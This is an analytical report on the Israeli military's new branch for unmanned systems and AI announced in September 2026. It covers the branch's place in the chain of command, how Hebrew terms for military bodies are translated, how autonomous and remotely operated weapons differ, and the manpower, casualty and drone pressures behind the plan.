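# The Israeli military's new branch for AI and unmanned systems (September 2026)

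## How Israel's military and Defense Ministry divide the work

On 8 September 2026, Lt. Gen. Eyal Zamir, chief of staff of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), announced that the military would form a new branch for unmanned systems and artificial intelligence. He ordered it to open at Hanukkah, which runs from 4 to 12 December in 2026.

An unmanned system is a vehicle or weapon with no person aboard, whether a soldier controls it remotely or software does. The IDF already has many of them. Until now it has spread them, along with its use of AI, across the ground forces, the air force and the navy, L'Orient Today reported in *Israeli army to launch 'unmanned systems and AI' branch*. What a separate branch could change depends on who commands Israel's soldiers, who develops and buys their equipment, and who operates it. English-language coverage makes this harder to follow because translators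 use the same few words for Hebrew terms of quite different significance.

### Who commands

The IDF is a single organization headed by the chief of staff, Zamir. Under Israel's Basic Law on the military, the chief of staff is subject to the authority of the government and subordinate to the defense minister, who in 2026 is Israel Katz, a civilian politician. Katz also has a say over senior posts. A round of appointments that Zamir settled in October 2026 was still subject to Katz's approval (Ben Kimon, 2026, *Israel unveils new IDF 'Space Force' to prepare for warfare beyond Earth*).

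The heads of the IDF's services, regional commands and directorates sit on the General Staff, the top command under the chief of staff. The three services, which are the air force, the navy and the ground forces, each raise, train and equip forces for one environment. A regional command runs operations in one part of the country and across the nearest border. Central Command, for example, covers the West Bank and has regional brigades there. A directorate does one job for the whole military, such as planning, intelligence or communications.

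Israeli officers separate building a force from using it. The ground forces train and equip a tank brigade, but a regional command sends it into battle. The air force and the navy do more of both. In his 8 September speech to new naval officers, which the IDF published in full as *נאומו המלא של הרמטכ"ל, רב-אלוף אייל זמיר* (2026), Zamir said the navy had supported ground troops in the war's nearby arenas and had led the campaign by itself in some of the distant ones. A new service for unmanned systems could either prepare drone units for others to use or fight with them itself. Zamir said only that it would be responsible for the field.

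The General Staff does much of the work of building the force years in advance. The Jerusalem Post reported that at a meeting on force-building in August 2026, Zamir told the generals to plan at least three years ahead and adjust budgets to match. The deputy chief of staff, Maj. Gen. Tamir Yadai, then presented the planning process, which several of the generals found unclear. The current multi-year plan, Hoshen, covers 2026 to 2030.

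### Who develops, buys and operates

The Defense Ministry, which is separate from the IDF, runs the large development projects and signs the contracts with companies. Its research arm is the Directorate of Defense Research and Development, known by the Hebrew acronym MAFAT and abbreviated as DDR&D in the ministry's English releases.

The ministry has civilian leadership, but soldiers and former soldiers fill many of its senior posts. Its director general, Amir Baram, is a major general in the reserves, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel Defense Prize 2026 Awarded to IDF, Mossad, ISA, Defense Industries* (2026). The head of MAFAT, Daniel Gold, is a retired brigadier general. In the ministry's *Israel MOD Establishes AI and Autonomy Administration*, Gold described bringing together everyone "from researchers to operators" in a new MAFAT office for AI and autonomous systems.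 MAFAT also has a military research and development unit under Benny Aminov, whom the ministry's *This is the First Robotics War* identifies as a brigadier general. People who serve or recently served in the military can therefore manage a technology throughout its transfer from the ministry to the army.

Large equipment shows the usual sequence most clearly. The ministry ran the project to develop and build Israel's sixth submarine, and marked its launch in Germany in *Amid the Ongoing War, the IDF Reveals Its Sixth Submarine, INS Drakon*. By the time of Zamir's speech, a navy crew was sailing it home. Iron Beam, a laser for shooting down rockets and drones, followed the same sequence. In December 2025 the ministry and the manufacturer, Rafael, handed the first operational system to the IDF, according to the ministry's *Israel MOD and Rafael Deliver First Operational High-Power Laser System*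 (2025).

The division of work is less clear for satellites, which involve three or four organizations. Blizovsky (2026) writes in *לפי דיווח*, an article on the Hebrew science site Hayadan, that the ministry and Israel Aerospace Industries develop and launch them. According to The Yeshiva World's *IDF EXPANSION*, the air force is responsible for launches, and Unit 9900 of Military Intelligence operates the reconnaissance satellites once they reach orbit. Both accounts may be right, since a launch can need both a ministry project team and an air force crew.

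Small drones are used at much lower levels of the army. The IDF plans to form new battalions specializing in drones, robotics, surveillance and precision munitions within two infantry brigades, Golani and Nahal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF to form specialized infantry battalions within Golani, Nahal brigades*. Infantry soldiers will operate these drones.

### What "branch", "brigade" and "division" translate

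The word for the new body in the 8 September speech is *zroa*, literally "arm", which is the Hebrew term for a military service. Nearly all English reports translated it as "branch", which is fair, but "branch" is also used for smaller bodies. The table lists the relevant Hebrew terms with the usual rank of the officer in charge. Israeli ranks rise from colonel to brigadier general to major general, and the chief of staff is a lieutenant general.

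| Hebrew | What it is | Usual head | English versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *zroa* | A top-level force, such as the navy | Major general | Service, arm, branch, command |
| *agaf* | A General Staff department for one function | Major general | Directorate, branch |
| *heil* | A professional body, such as the Armored Corps; also an everyday word for the air force and navy | Varies | Corps, force, branch |
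| *ugda* | A field formation of several brigades | Brigadier general | Division |
| *hativa*, in the field | A fighting formation of several battalions | Colonel | Brigade |
| *hativa*, on a staff | A department inside a directorate or headquarters | Brigadier general | Brigade, division, branch |

A *zroa* would be a peer of the air force, whereas a *heil* would be a peer of the Armored Corps, which belongs to the ground forces. Reports over the summer of 2026 disagreed on which the new body would be. On 29 June the news site Walla, in *הרמטכ"ל* (2026), reported that Zamir had promised a *heil* for robotics and drones. In July JNS's *Zamir* (2026) described a new "General Staff organizational structure", a term too vague to settle the question. By 5 August, in *הרמטכ"ל מקדם את זרוע הרובוטים בצה"ל* (2026), Walla was calling it a *zroa* of robots, and its report on the September speech, *אח"י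 דרקון היא הצוללת הראשונה* (2026), used the same word.

The plan may have grown between June and August, or the wording in June may have been careless. Zamir called the navy a *zroa* in one sentence of his speech and a *heil* in another, so the terms should be read with some caution. The September text is better evidence because it comes from the IDF itself. According to that text, the new body is a service, so L'Orient Today's phrase "fourth branch" is accurate if "branch" means service.

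NEWSru.co.il's *ЦАХАЛ создает войска искусственного интеллекта и роботов* (2026) gave Russian readers a different impression by calling the new body a *rod voisk* (arm of troops), which in Russian military usage is a step below a full service.

*Hativa* is more confusing because the Hebrew press uses it for different kinds of bodies. In the October appointments, Zamir's meeting approved officers for three of them, as Ben Kimon's *הקמת חטיבות החלל והרובוטיקה, והמפקד הראשון של חטיבת הטנקים שחזרה לחיים* (2026) reported. The first is the 500th, a tank formation that the IDF disbanded in 2003 and is now reviving under an officer who will become a colonel. The second, for space, belongs to the Planning Directorate, and the third, for robotics, belongs to the Depth Command, a headquarters for operations far from Israel's borders. The space and robotics bodies will each have a brigadier general in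 charge and two department heads who will become colonels.

Ben Kimon's English-language report used the terms "Space Brigade" and "robotics brigade" under a headline about a "Space Force". He explained that the space body would not be a brigade in the combat sense. The Yeshiva World reported the same decisions as creating a "Space Division" and a "Robotics Division under the Depth Corps", but still called the tank formation a brigade. Someone who read both reports could easily think there were four new organizations instead of two. "Division" is also misleading because it is the usual English translation of *ugda*, a formation of thousands of soldiers.

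In December, The Jerusalem Post's *Eyal Zamir warns how AI 'allows enemies to narrow tech gaps'* called the space body a "branch". It reported that Zamir had announced new branches for AI, robotics and space, and that the space branch would eventually become an independent command, with a major general on the General Staff beside the heads of the air force, navy and ground forces. Blizovsky's September article describes the space body as a *hativa* under a brigadier general that might one day become a *zroa* under a major general. The body for unmanned systems is already titled a *zroa*, so it need not wait for the same promotion, as the English word "branch" could suggest. However, Zamir's speech gave no rank for its commander, which would be stronger evidence of its status than the title.

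The reports also differ on where the space body sits in the military, and translation does not explain the difference. Blizovsky, relaying a report in the newspaper Israel Hayom, put it directly under the deputy chief of staff, while the October announcement put it in the Planning Directorate. Either the plan changed or the first report was wrong.

The "hub" in Greenberg's January 2025 Defense News article, *Israel creates hub to hasten military AI, autonomy research*, is the Defense Ministry's MAFAT office for AI and autonomous systems, not the army's new branch. Calcalist's *IDF to create new branch for AI and autonomous warfare* correctly distinguishes the office, which the ministry set up in 2025, from the branch the army is now adding.

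### Who steers, who finds the target, who decides to fire

"Unmanned" means only that nobody is aboard, while "autonomous" refers to the tasks a machine carries out without a person directing each step. L'Orient Today's list of Israel's unmanned equipment includes armored vehicles that the army has packed with explosives and sent into Gaza and Lebanon. Such a vehicle can be as simple as a large remote-controlled car.

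A small armed drone sent to destroy a rocket launcher may be remotely operated. In that case, one soldier watches its video feed, steers it, spots the launcher and gives the order to fire. If the radio link fails, the attack normally fails too.

A partly autonomous version of the drone flies itself to the area and holds its position in the wind. Software scans the camera images and draws a box around a vehicle that resembles a launcher. The soldier looks at the image and approves or refuses the strike. This arrangement, in which a person must approve each use of force, is called a "human in the loop".

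In the fully autonomous case, the soldier sets an area, a time limit and a description of the target, then launches the drone. The drone finds a vehicle that fits the description and attacks it without further approval. A person has still made a decision, but before launch, and about a type of target rather than a particular vehicle and whatever is next to it. Some designs fall between the last two cases. In these, the drone reports its target and attacks unless the soldier cancels in time.

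The same airframe could fly all of these missions, and a software update could switch it from one to another. Counts of "autonomous systems" therefore show little about who decides to fire. Yaron Sarig, head of the ministry's AI and autonomy office, said in December 2025 that tens of thousands of such systems had been used in the war, according to Calcalist. The figure covered everything from drone swarms to ground robots, and could include drones that only fly their own routes as well as drones that choose their own targets.

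Reports of Zamir's speech blurred the same distinction. In Hebrew he said that unmanned systems would operate beside manned combat teams or in "independent" missions (*atzma'iyot*). NEWSru.co.il translated this as "autonomous" missions. Calcalist's report and *Robotics wars* (Swan, 2026), in the Jewish Chronicle, both put "autonomous warfare" in their headlines. An independent mission is one that no manned unit joins, and a soldier can still steer the drone by hand throughout. Earlier in the speech, Zamir used a form of the same adjective when he said that the navy, with all its crews, led distant campaigns independently. He spoke of "autonomous" capabilities once, when he promised the navy new equipment for use above and below the surface. He did not say which tasks that equipment would do by itself, and he did not address who would decide to fire anywhere in the speech.

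Unlike these machines, a decision-support system only advises people. It takes in data and proposes targets or actions, which a person then acts on or ignores. L'Orient Today gives the best-known Israeli example, Lavender, which the magazines +972 and Local Call described in 2024. By their account, it classified tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Lavender only produced names, and people ordered the strikes.

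Advisory software does not necessarily leave people with more control. Intelligence sources told the magazines that for many lower-level targets the human check took a few seconds. An operator who studies the video before approving a partly autonomous drone's target may exercise more judgment than an officer working through a list at that speed. Advisory software and partly autonomous drones also differ little technically, since a program that recognizes launchers in images can send its results to an analyst's screen or to a drone's steering. The new branch's name includes both unmanned systems and artificial intelligence, but the capabilities Zamir said it would build, at sea, on land and in the air, were all robotic.

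## What was announced and what the branch is to do

Reporters recorded Zamir raising the plan for the branch at least six times between late June and early December 2026. The best evidence is the IDF's Hebrew text of his 8 September speech, which is five pages long and mostly about the navy. In three short paragraphs on the branch, Zamir makes it responsible for unmanned systems and AI and says when the IDF will inaugurate it. Most of the more specific tasks in news reports are the reporters' own paraphrase or inference.

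### From a promised corps to an announced service

Walla published the earliest report, a news flash about a corps for robotics and drones, on the evening of 29 June. The headline did not mention AI.

By 8 July the plan included AI. At a National Security College graduation ceremony, Zamir said the IDF would soon finalize a General Staff structure for robotics, drones and AI, according to a paraphrase by JNS. JNS quoted him as saying the aim was for the IDF to lead the world in unmanned systems "in both defense and offense".

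Zamir raised the subject with the General Staff at the force-building meeting on Monday, 3 August. The meeting was closed and lasted about three and a half hours, longer than planned. The known details come from a 5 August report by Walla, which described the discussion as classified. The Jerusalem Post retold the report in English.

The two versions differ on how far the plan had come. Walla wrote in its headline that Zamir was advancing the service of robots, as if work had already begun. The Jerusalem Post wrote that Zamir thought an autonomous systems branch should be established, which sounds more like an opinion than a decision. The Jerusalem Post's version fits the September speech better, because Zamir said in the speech that he had settled the matter only the week before.

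Both versions emphasize robots in the air and on land, with the sea to follow later. Zamir put the sea first when he listed the three environments on 8 September, but he was speaking to naval officers, so the order probably reflects his audience rather than a new priority.

The body's name also kept changing. It referred to robotics and drones in June, robotics, drones and AI in July, robots or autonomous systems in August, and unmanned systems and AI in September. Reporters were paraphrasing for much of this time, so some of the changes may be theirs. Still, every version mentions robots or unmanned systems, while only the July and September versions mention AI, which is some evidence that the plan was first about machines and that AI was added later.

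### The announcement in Haifa

Zamir announced the new branch on Tuesday, 8 September, at the graduation of the 153rd naval officers' course at the Haifa naval base. According to the IDF's text, he said he had decided in the past week to establish it. He called this a historic reorganization and a once-in-a-generation change.

Reporters described the decision differently. NEWSru.co.il wrote that Zamir had signed an order. Calcalist wrote that the plans were final, and JNS's *IDF to launch new branch dedicated to AI, unmanned systems* (2026) reported that he had finalized the branch's establishment. A signed order would probably set out the branch's powers and its place in the chain of command. Zamir did not mention an order, though his wording is compatible with one. He presented the decision as his own and did not mention approval by the defense minister or the government.

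L'Orient Today used the phrase "fourth branch", citing Israeli media reports, but Zamir did not use it in the speech either. He spoke only of a "new" service.

Zamir said he had ordered the IDF to inaugurate the service "already this coming Hanukkah". The Hebrew verb shares its root with the holiday's name, which means "dedication". Several reports instead gave a date for the start of operations. L'Orient Today wrote that the branch would begin operating by early December, and the Jewish Chronicle expected it to be "up and running" by then. An inauguration can be little more than a ceremony. If the branch has to take people and equipment from other parts of the military, it could open in December but start work much later. Hanukkah also lasts until 12 December, so an opening on the last day would meet Zamir's date but miss the "early December" of the English reports.

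The translations differ from the Hebrew in two other places. In the Hebrew, Zamir said the battlefield was changing fast and that the IDF was "required" to change with it. In Calcalist and L'Orient Today he says "we are changing with it", which describes a change already happening rather than an obligation. He also said unmanned systems would increase operational "effectiveness" on the battlefield, meaning better results, but both outlets have operational "activity", meaning more operations. Their English sentences match almost word for word, and NEWSru.co.il's Russian version also has "activity". All three probably worked from a shared translation or a shorter press release, so their agreement adds little support for the wording.

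### The mandate

The table sets the tasks that reports have given the branch against the IDF's text of the speech.

| Task | What Zamir said on 8 September | Source of the reported task |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for the field | The new service "will be entrusted with" it | Zamir's words |
| Developing robots for air, land and sea | Such capabilities "will be built"; he did not say by whom | Summaries by JNS, NEWSru.co.il and Calcalist |
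| Overseeing the robots' deployment | Nothing | Summary by the Jewish Chronicle |
| Working beside manned units | Unmanned systems will operate "alongside manned combat teams" | Zamir's words, about the machines |
| Carrying out independent missions | Unmanned systems will also operate "in independent missions" | Zamir's words, about the machines |

The quotations that JNS credited to an IDF statement match Zamir's speech, so the statement does not seem to be a second source. None of these reports quotes a written order or any other officer on what the branch will do.

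Responsibility for the field is therefore the only task that Zamir gave the branch. This could mean taking over the drones and robots that the three existing services now run, or only setting technical standards, training operators and advising on purchases while every unit kept its own machines. NEWSru.co.il leaned toward the broader reading, writing that the branch was meant to unite the field under one structure and speed up its development and use. That explanation is the outlet's own, and Zamir did not say that any existing unit would move.

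#### Developing the robots

It is unclear who will develop the robotic capabilities, and Calcalist's article gives three different accounts. Its opening summary says the new organization will develop them. Later the article says the branch "will oversee" them, and near the end it says the military as a whole will develop them. Zamir's sentence can be read in all three ways.

"Will be built" more likely refers to force-building than to engineering robots. The verb has the same root as *binyan koach*, the Israeli term for force-building, which covers buying equipment, forming units and training them as well as inventing anything new. In this sense, a branch could build a robotic capability with machines that the Defense Ministry had bought from a company. If the branch engineered robots itself, it would be moving into work that the ministry now leads, and nothing in the speech suggests such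 a change.

#### Overseeing their deployment

Overseeing deployment is the least well supported of the branch's reported tasks, since it rests on one sentence in a short newsletter item. The Jewish Chronicle did not say whether "deployment" meant issuing robots to units, which is a matter of supply and training, or sending them into battle, which is a matter of command.

The speech contains one clue about who would operate the machines. Zamir told the new officers that the navy, too, would benefit from the branch, by taking in advanced and autonomous capabilities for use above and below the surface. The noun he used, *klita*, is the usual Hebrew term for taking new equipment into service. On a natural reading, the branch would prepare robotic vessels and the navy would then own and operate them. This is some evidence against the branch commanding all of Israel's military robots, but not strong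 evidence, because Zamir was speaking at a naval graduation and had good reason to describe the branch as a benefit to the navy.

#### Working beside manned units

The idea of mixed forces is well documented as Zamir's own and predates the branch. In January 2025, when he was director general of the Defense Ministry, he said the future battlefield would have "integrated teams of soldiers and autonomous systems", according to the Israel Ministry of Defense. He was marking the opening of the ministry's AI and Autonomy Administration, which is the research "hub" in Greenberg's report and is separate from the branch. Zamir called it the ministry's first new administration in more than two decades. The branch is the second new organization for this technology that he has announced in under two years.

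He has not described how a mixed force would work. A drone team from the branch could join an infantry battalion for one operation, in which case the branch would need combat units of its own. Or the battalion could have its own drones and operators, trained to the branch's standards, and the branch might then need only instructors and a small headquarters.

#### Carrying out independent missions

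There is less evidence for independent missions. Zamir mentioned them in September, in the same sentence as the manned combat teams, and gave no example. The Yeshiva World's *AI REVOLUTION*, which covers his November speech, describes future combat as manned units fighting alongside unmanned systems. It doesn't mention separate missions for the machines, but the article is short and may have left them out. Calcalist suggested that robots could be an alternative to putting soldiers in danger in some missions. This is the reporter's inference, though it fits Zamir's statement that the systems would save lives. What "independent" would mean for human control is a separate legal question.

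### Be'er Sheva, Tel Aviv and the opening

On Monday, 2 November, the General Staff and the brigade commanders met for a forum on military uses of AI at a new IDF campus for communications and technology in Be'er Sheva. They saw how the IDF could build AI into defensive and offensive systems and use it to analyze information and speed up decisions. In his speech, Zamir warned that commanders who cannot make full use of technology will fail in their missions. The next day, הטוני (2026) published a longer Hebrew version of his remarks in *AI משנה את שדה הקרב באופן המהיר, העמוק והדרמטי בהיסטוריה*. In it, Zamir adds that the IDF's duty to lead in innovation includes taking in and embedding new capabilities.

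Reports of the forum disagree on whether the branch already existed. The Yeshiva World wrote that the IDF "has set up" the branch, while the business newspaper Globes (2026) wrote the same evening, in *צה"ל מקים זרוע חדשה לבינה מלאכותית ולמערכות רובוטיות*, that the IDF was promoting its establishment. In The Yeshiva World's headline, Zamir "unveils" the branch, which he had announced in Haifa eight weeks earlier.

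Globes is more likely to be right, because the date Zamir had set was still a month away and a later report also treats the branch as unfinished. The Yeshiva World uses one verb for the branch and for two divisions inside the communications and cyber defense directorate, one for AI and one for the electromagnetic spectrum, though the three may have been at different stages.

The forum also makes it less clear what "AI" in the branch's title covers. Zamir was asking every commander to use AI, and the communications directorate has its own AI division. He has not said which AI work would be left for the branch, or whether it would handle only the software that runs aboard unmanned systems.

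Zamir returned to the subject on 2 December at a defense technology conference at Tel Aviv University. Sky News Arabia (2026), in *الجيش الإسرائيلي يستعد لإنشاء قيادة عسكرية لشعبة "الفضاء"*, described a single branch for unmanned systems and AI, as Zamir had in September, and said "efforts" to establish it were continuing. The Jerusalem Post referred to "new branches" for AI, robotics and space, which could suggest that AI and robotics would each have their own branch. Its article does not give an opening date or name a commander.

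News searches on 6 December 2026 found no report that the branch had opened or that its commander had been named. The searches were brief and six days of the holiday remained, so this does not show that the opening was late or that the post was empty. The IDF may also withhold the name. Ben Kimon reported that when Zamir chose a head for the new space body in October, the military identified the officer only as "Brig. Gen. S."

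### What officials have not disclosed

The rank of the branch's commander is still unknown. Zamir promised the future space command a major general on the General Staff, but reports of the December speech mention no such promise for the new branch.

No official has said how many soldiers or units the branch will have. Staffing it may be difficult. In his July speech, Zamir said the IDF was close to the minimum size it needed for the threats it faced and had to grow significantly. Unless recruitment increases, the branch would have to take most of its people from existing units, and Zamir has not said which ones.

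The branch has no public budget either. The Yeshiva World reported that the IDF was advancing its plan for mixed manned and unmanned forces within Hoshen, the multi-year plan, which suggests that at least some of the branch's money would come from Hoshen. In Haifa, Zamir said Hoshen would bring the navy Reshef-class missile boats, among other things, but he named no vehicle, weapon or program for the new branch.

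It is also unclear whether the branch will command units in combat. Some existing services do and others do not, so its status as a service does not settle the question. The passage about the navy suggests that it will supply other branches. Independent missions would need a commander, but that could just as easily be a regional command or an existing service as the branch itself.

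## Why the army wants it

The general reasons Zamir gave for the branch in September, such as saving lives, would justify buying more robots in almost any year. Other statements by Israeli officers, and figures the IDF and the Defense Ministry released in 2026, show more specific pressures on the military. These pressures are well documented, but their link to the branch is mostly inferred, because Zamir does not explain in any of his reported speeches why the robots need their own branch.

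### Too few soldiers

Yehoshua's *IDF pushes manpower revolution to avert crisis amid shortage of 12,000 soldiers* (2026) reports that the IDF was short of about 12,000 soldiers in August 2026, including roughly 7,500 combat troops. Yehoshua's *IDF needs 12,000 more soldiers as political compromises threaten Haredi recruitment efforts* (2026) gives the same IDF figures for 8 November. On that day, The Jerusalem Post's *IDF recalls discharged soldiers amid manpower crisis* carried a Walla report of a shortage of about 15,000. Neither article explains the difference. The lower figure is safer to use because Yehoshua attributes it to the IDF.

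The army is short of soldiers even though it has grown, because it now holds much more ground. Before 7 October 2023, when Hamas led an attack on Israel from Gaza, four battalions guarded the Gaza border. By August 2026 there were 16, some inside the Gaza Strip. The number on the Lebanese front rose from four to 15, Yehoshua reported.

Reservists fill much of the gap. Brig. Gen. Benny Ben Ari, the IDF's chief reserve officer, said they used to serve 20 days once every three years (Ben Kimon, 2026, *‘We’re still short on combat troops’*). In July 2026 a senior IDF official objected to calling them up for "another hundred days" that year, 15 times the old yearly average, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF soldiers reportedly to begin reserve duty immediately after service ends*.

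A rough calculation shows why the burden is so heavy. The IDF warned in June that it needed 8,000 reservists a day (Yehoshua, *IDF warns 8,000 reservists a day needed as conscription law stalls*, 2026). If that means 8,000 on duty at any time, reservists must serve a total of about 2.9 million days a year. That would take almost 440,000 people at the old rate, or about 29,000 serving a hundred days each.

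The IDF has added more than 130,000 reservists since October 2023, Ben Kimon reported, though military censorship bars publication of the exact totals. A senior personnel officer, Brig. Gen. Amir Vadmani, told a parliamentary committee on 25 November that the reserve force had grown by about 35 percent, according to i24NEWS's *Head of the IDF Manpower Directorate’s staff warns* (2026). He also said the military was having great difficulty keeping combat commanders.

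New conscripts are unlikely to close the gap soon. Mandatory service was due to fall to 30 months, and commanders warned in July that the army could lose five battalions unless parliament extended service, according to Ben Kimon's *'Nobody at the top really cares'* (2026). The IDF wants service to last 36 months and wants more recruits from the ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) community, most of whose young men do not enlist. Yehoshua reported that the IDF expected about 4,300 Haredi recruits in 2026, up from 2,800 the year before, but that only about a quarter of current Haredi recruits enter combat units.

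Officials have linked this shortage to autonomous weapons at least once. According to a subheading in Greenberg's January 2025 article on the Defense Ministry's separate AI and Autonomy Administration, officials were counting on such weapons for "manpower-intensive wars". Zamir has been more cautious. In July he asked for both more robots and more soldiers in the same speech. In late November, i24NEWS reported him saying that the shortage of combat soldiers "has not changed", well after he had announced the branch.

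### How many soldiers a robot could save

A robot saves manpower only if it takes fewer people to run than the soldiers it replaces. Researchers who study how people control robots estimate one part of this with a formula called fan-out, which gives the number of robots that one operator can handle:

robots per operator = (time a robot can be left alone ÷ time it needs attention) + 1

Suppose a ground robot can patrol by itself for 4 minutes and then needs 1 minute of an operator's attention, perhaps to choose a new route. During those 4 minutes, the operator can spend a minute on each of four other robots, so one person can run five. If jamming disrupts the robots' navigation so that they can work alone for only 2 minutes, one person can run only three.

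The table applies the formula to a made-up force of 60 robots.

| Situation | Minutes alone | Minutes of attention | Robots per operator | Operators for 60 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good conditions | 4 | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| Jamming halves the time alone | 2 | 1 | 3 | 20 |
| Operator checks each decision for longer | 4 | 2 | 3 | 20 |
| Pilot steers by hand throughout | 0 | 1 | 1 | 60 |

A small attack drone that a pilot flies through its camera belongs in the last row. It may keep the pilot out of danger, but each drone still needs a pilot. The third row shows a drawback of human control, because an operator who takes longer over each decision can manage fewer robots.

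Fan-out is also optimistic for combat because it assumes that the robots need help one after another, whereas in an ambush several may need it at once. It leaves out the crews who repair, charge and transport the machines. If 60 robots needed 20 such people, the force would take 32 people instead of 12 in good conditions, and 40 instead of 20 under jamming.

The support crews may also be hard to find. The IDF is losing engineers and programmers to better-paid civilian jobs, according to the Walla report in The Jerusalem Post. A new branch for robots and AI would need many of the same people, so it could worsen the shortage of technical staff while reducing the shortage of infantry.

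The number of soldiers a robot replaces depends on the task. A robot that enters a house ahead of a squad replaces nobody, because the squad still has to go in. Robots could replace more soldiers in border surveillance, where one person at a screen can in principle cover ground that would otherwise need several patrols. Israel had already tried this on the Gaza border.

### The fence on 7 October

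Before the war, cameras and remote-controlled guns on the Gaza fence let soldiers in control rooms watch the border and fire along it. On 7 October 2023, the attackers disabled cameras and guns, and soldiers at the affected screens could no longer see the fence or defend it remotely. Few battalions were nearby to take over.

The fan-out formula can show how jamming reduces the number of robots one person can manage, but it applies only while the robots work and stay connected to their operator. When an attack breaks the equipment or cuts its connection, the number of soldiers nearby matters more than the number of robots per operator.

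The fence was part of a wider policy. Under pressure from governments that wanted to cut defense spending, the IDF had relied on a small, technologically advanced standing force, with reservists for emergencies. Israelis called this approach the "small and smart army". Yehoshua wrote that the idea received its "final burial" on the morning of the attack.

The IDF has responded mainly with more soldiers. Its Southern Command has quadrupled the number of battalions at Gaza and set up about 40 new outposts, according to the military's third-anniversary report, which The Jerusalem Post covered in *Military releases report of defense accomplishments on Oct. 7 anniversary*. Some of these troops hold territory inside Gaza, so not all of the increase is for border defense.

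The IDF's inquiries into the attack also shaped its multi-year plan, Hoshen. Levaton writes in *Zamir unveils multi-year plan for reinvigorating IDF after two years of war* that the plan draws on lessons from 7 October and includes fortifying the borders against infiltration. The Jerusalem Post reported that the plan also gives the air force a new task, helping land forces stop a ground invasion. These accounts give no specific finding about the fence's cameras and guns, so it is hard to tell how far the IDF's investigators blamed the technology.

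Zamir said in July that lessons from 7 October and the war that followed were a major reason for the turn to unmanned systems, according to JNS. In December he said Israel needed to be "both a large and smart military", The Jerusalem Post reported, which sounds like a correction of the old slogan. On this view, robots would support a larger army rather than make up for a smaller one.

The failure at the fence is strong evidence against guarding a border with remote equipment backed by few troops, but weaker evidence against mobile robots that accompany soldiers, since the soldiers can still fight when the robots fail.

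### Casualties

The IDF counted 970 deaths between 7 October 2023 and 7 October 2026. The figure includes soldiers, reservists and members of local security squads whose names the army had cleared for publication. NEWSru.co.il reported that 472 of them died in the ground operation in Gaza.

The Defense Ministry's total, published three days earlier, is 1,318. It covers more organizations, including the police and the Shin Bet security service, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Defense Ministry says 1,318 security personnel killed since Oct. 7*. The two numbers do not conflict, but only the lower one is close to a count of military deaths.

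The totals for the wounded differ even more. The IDF recorded 6,424 wounded soldiers, 958 of them seriously, but left out people who were not admitted to hospital or were evacuated for reasons unrelated to combat. The Defense Ministry's rehabilitation department, which also treats other security forces, had taken in nearly 30,000 people since the war began, up from about 20,000 a year earlier, according to *Human cost of war* (Ganot, 2026). About 63 percent had psychological injuries, and 62 percent were reservists.

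Palestinian losses were far higher. By 3 October 2026, the Gaza Health Ministry had counted more than 74,228 people killed, according to Xinhua's *Israel says 1,318 security personnel killed in 3 years of conflicts* (2026). The IDF estimates that it killed more than 24,000 fighters in Gaza. Zamir's argument that unmanned systems save lives, as reported, refers to Israeli soldiers.

On 4 November Zamir said the IDF now often sends robots into a combat area first to reduce harm to soldiers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Robots being used to reduce risks to soldiers in combat*. The IDF has also discussed sending them into tunnels and into houses that may contain explosives. This is the most straightforward case for the machines, since a bomb that destroys a robot might otherwise have killed someone. But Zamir gave no estimate of the deaths avoided, and the IDF's casualty figures do not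 show how many soldiers died where a robot could have gone first. About half of the 970 deaths in those figures occurred outside the Gaza ground operation, including those on 7 October.

Unmanned weapons can also endanger the soldiers who use them. The Jerusalem Post reported that in late September 2026 a drone landed and exploded inside an Israeli outpost in northern Gaza, killing the two reservists operating it.

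### Hezbollah's drones

In 2026, Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group backed by Iran, showed how dangerous cheap unmanned weapons could be to Israeli troops. Its main weapon after the April ceasefire was the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers through its onboard camera and crashes into a target. Most militaries stop such drones by jamming their radio link, but many of Hezbollah's have no radio link to jam because a thin fiber-optic cable connects them to the pilot.

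The first fatal strike on Israeli forces by a first-person-view drone came on 26 April, when one hit soldiers repairing a tank in southern Lebanon, according to *Fatal Hezbollah attack exposes gaps in IDF preparedness for first-person view drones* (Fabian, 2026). By 28 May, explosive drones had killed eight of the 12 Israelis who died on that front after the ceasefire, according to *Hezbollah drones emerge as deadliest threat on Lebanon front despite ceasefire* (Israel Hayom, 2026).

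Those eight included a tank transporter driver, a maintenance soldier, a welfare officer and a contractor operating an excavator. At least two died on the Israeli side of the border. Fan-out does not count transport and repair crews. These deaths show that such crews may also be within an enemy's reach, so moving soldiers from the front to support work does not necessarily make them safe.

Most of the drones miss. The Alma Center, an Israeli research group that studies the northern border, counted more than 80 launched at IDF forces over several weeks, of which about 15 hit (*Special Report*, 2026). That hit rate can still be worthwhile for the attacker because the drones are cheap. *Israel tested over 100 countermeasures, but Hezbollah FPV drones still threaten troops* (Crissy, 2026) cites an estimate of $300 to $400 each.

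That price probably does not apply to the long-range version. An analyst told Fabian that the cable costs about $30 a kilometer in bulk, and the IDF found that Hezbollah was launching from up to 15 kilometers away. Fifteen kilometers of cable would cost about $450, more than the reported price of the whole drone. Even at $1,000, though, the drone would be very cheap by military standards.

Israel was slow to prepare for fiber-optic drones. They appeared in Ukraine in spring 2024, but MAFAT, the Defense Ministry's research arm, did not publicly ask companies for solutions until 11 April 2026, Fabian reported. Israeli defense officials admitted to Israel Hayom that they had known about the threat and had not prepared adequately. By mid-August the IDF had tested more than 100 countermeasures without removing the danger. In addition to the branch, it has set up a new anti-drone formation.

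The Institute for the Study of War's *Hezbollah’s Pivot to FPV Drones Requires Israeli Overmatch* (2026) found that Hezbollah's drones restricted Israeli movement and forced many units to operate at night, but were unlikely to force a withdrawal at their current scale. Hezbollah largely paused its attacks after 26 June, though a drone seriously wounded an officer and two soldiers in mid-August.

The drones are a plausible reason for the branch, since Zamir's first reported promise of a robotics and drone corps came on 29 June, after two months of these losses. However, Hoshen had already called for more robots before the first fatal strike. The attacks therefore cannot have started the plan, but they probably made it more urgent.

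### A shrinking technological lead

On 2 December Zamir warned that AI was "allowing our enemies to narrow" technology gaps that Israel had taken decades to establish, The Jerusalem Post reported. This is the clearest reason he has given for including AI in the reorganization. But he made the remark almost three months after announcing the branch, and the article includes no example of an enemy using AI in this way.

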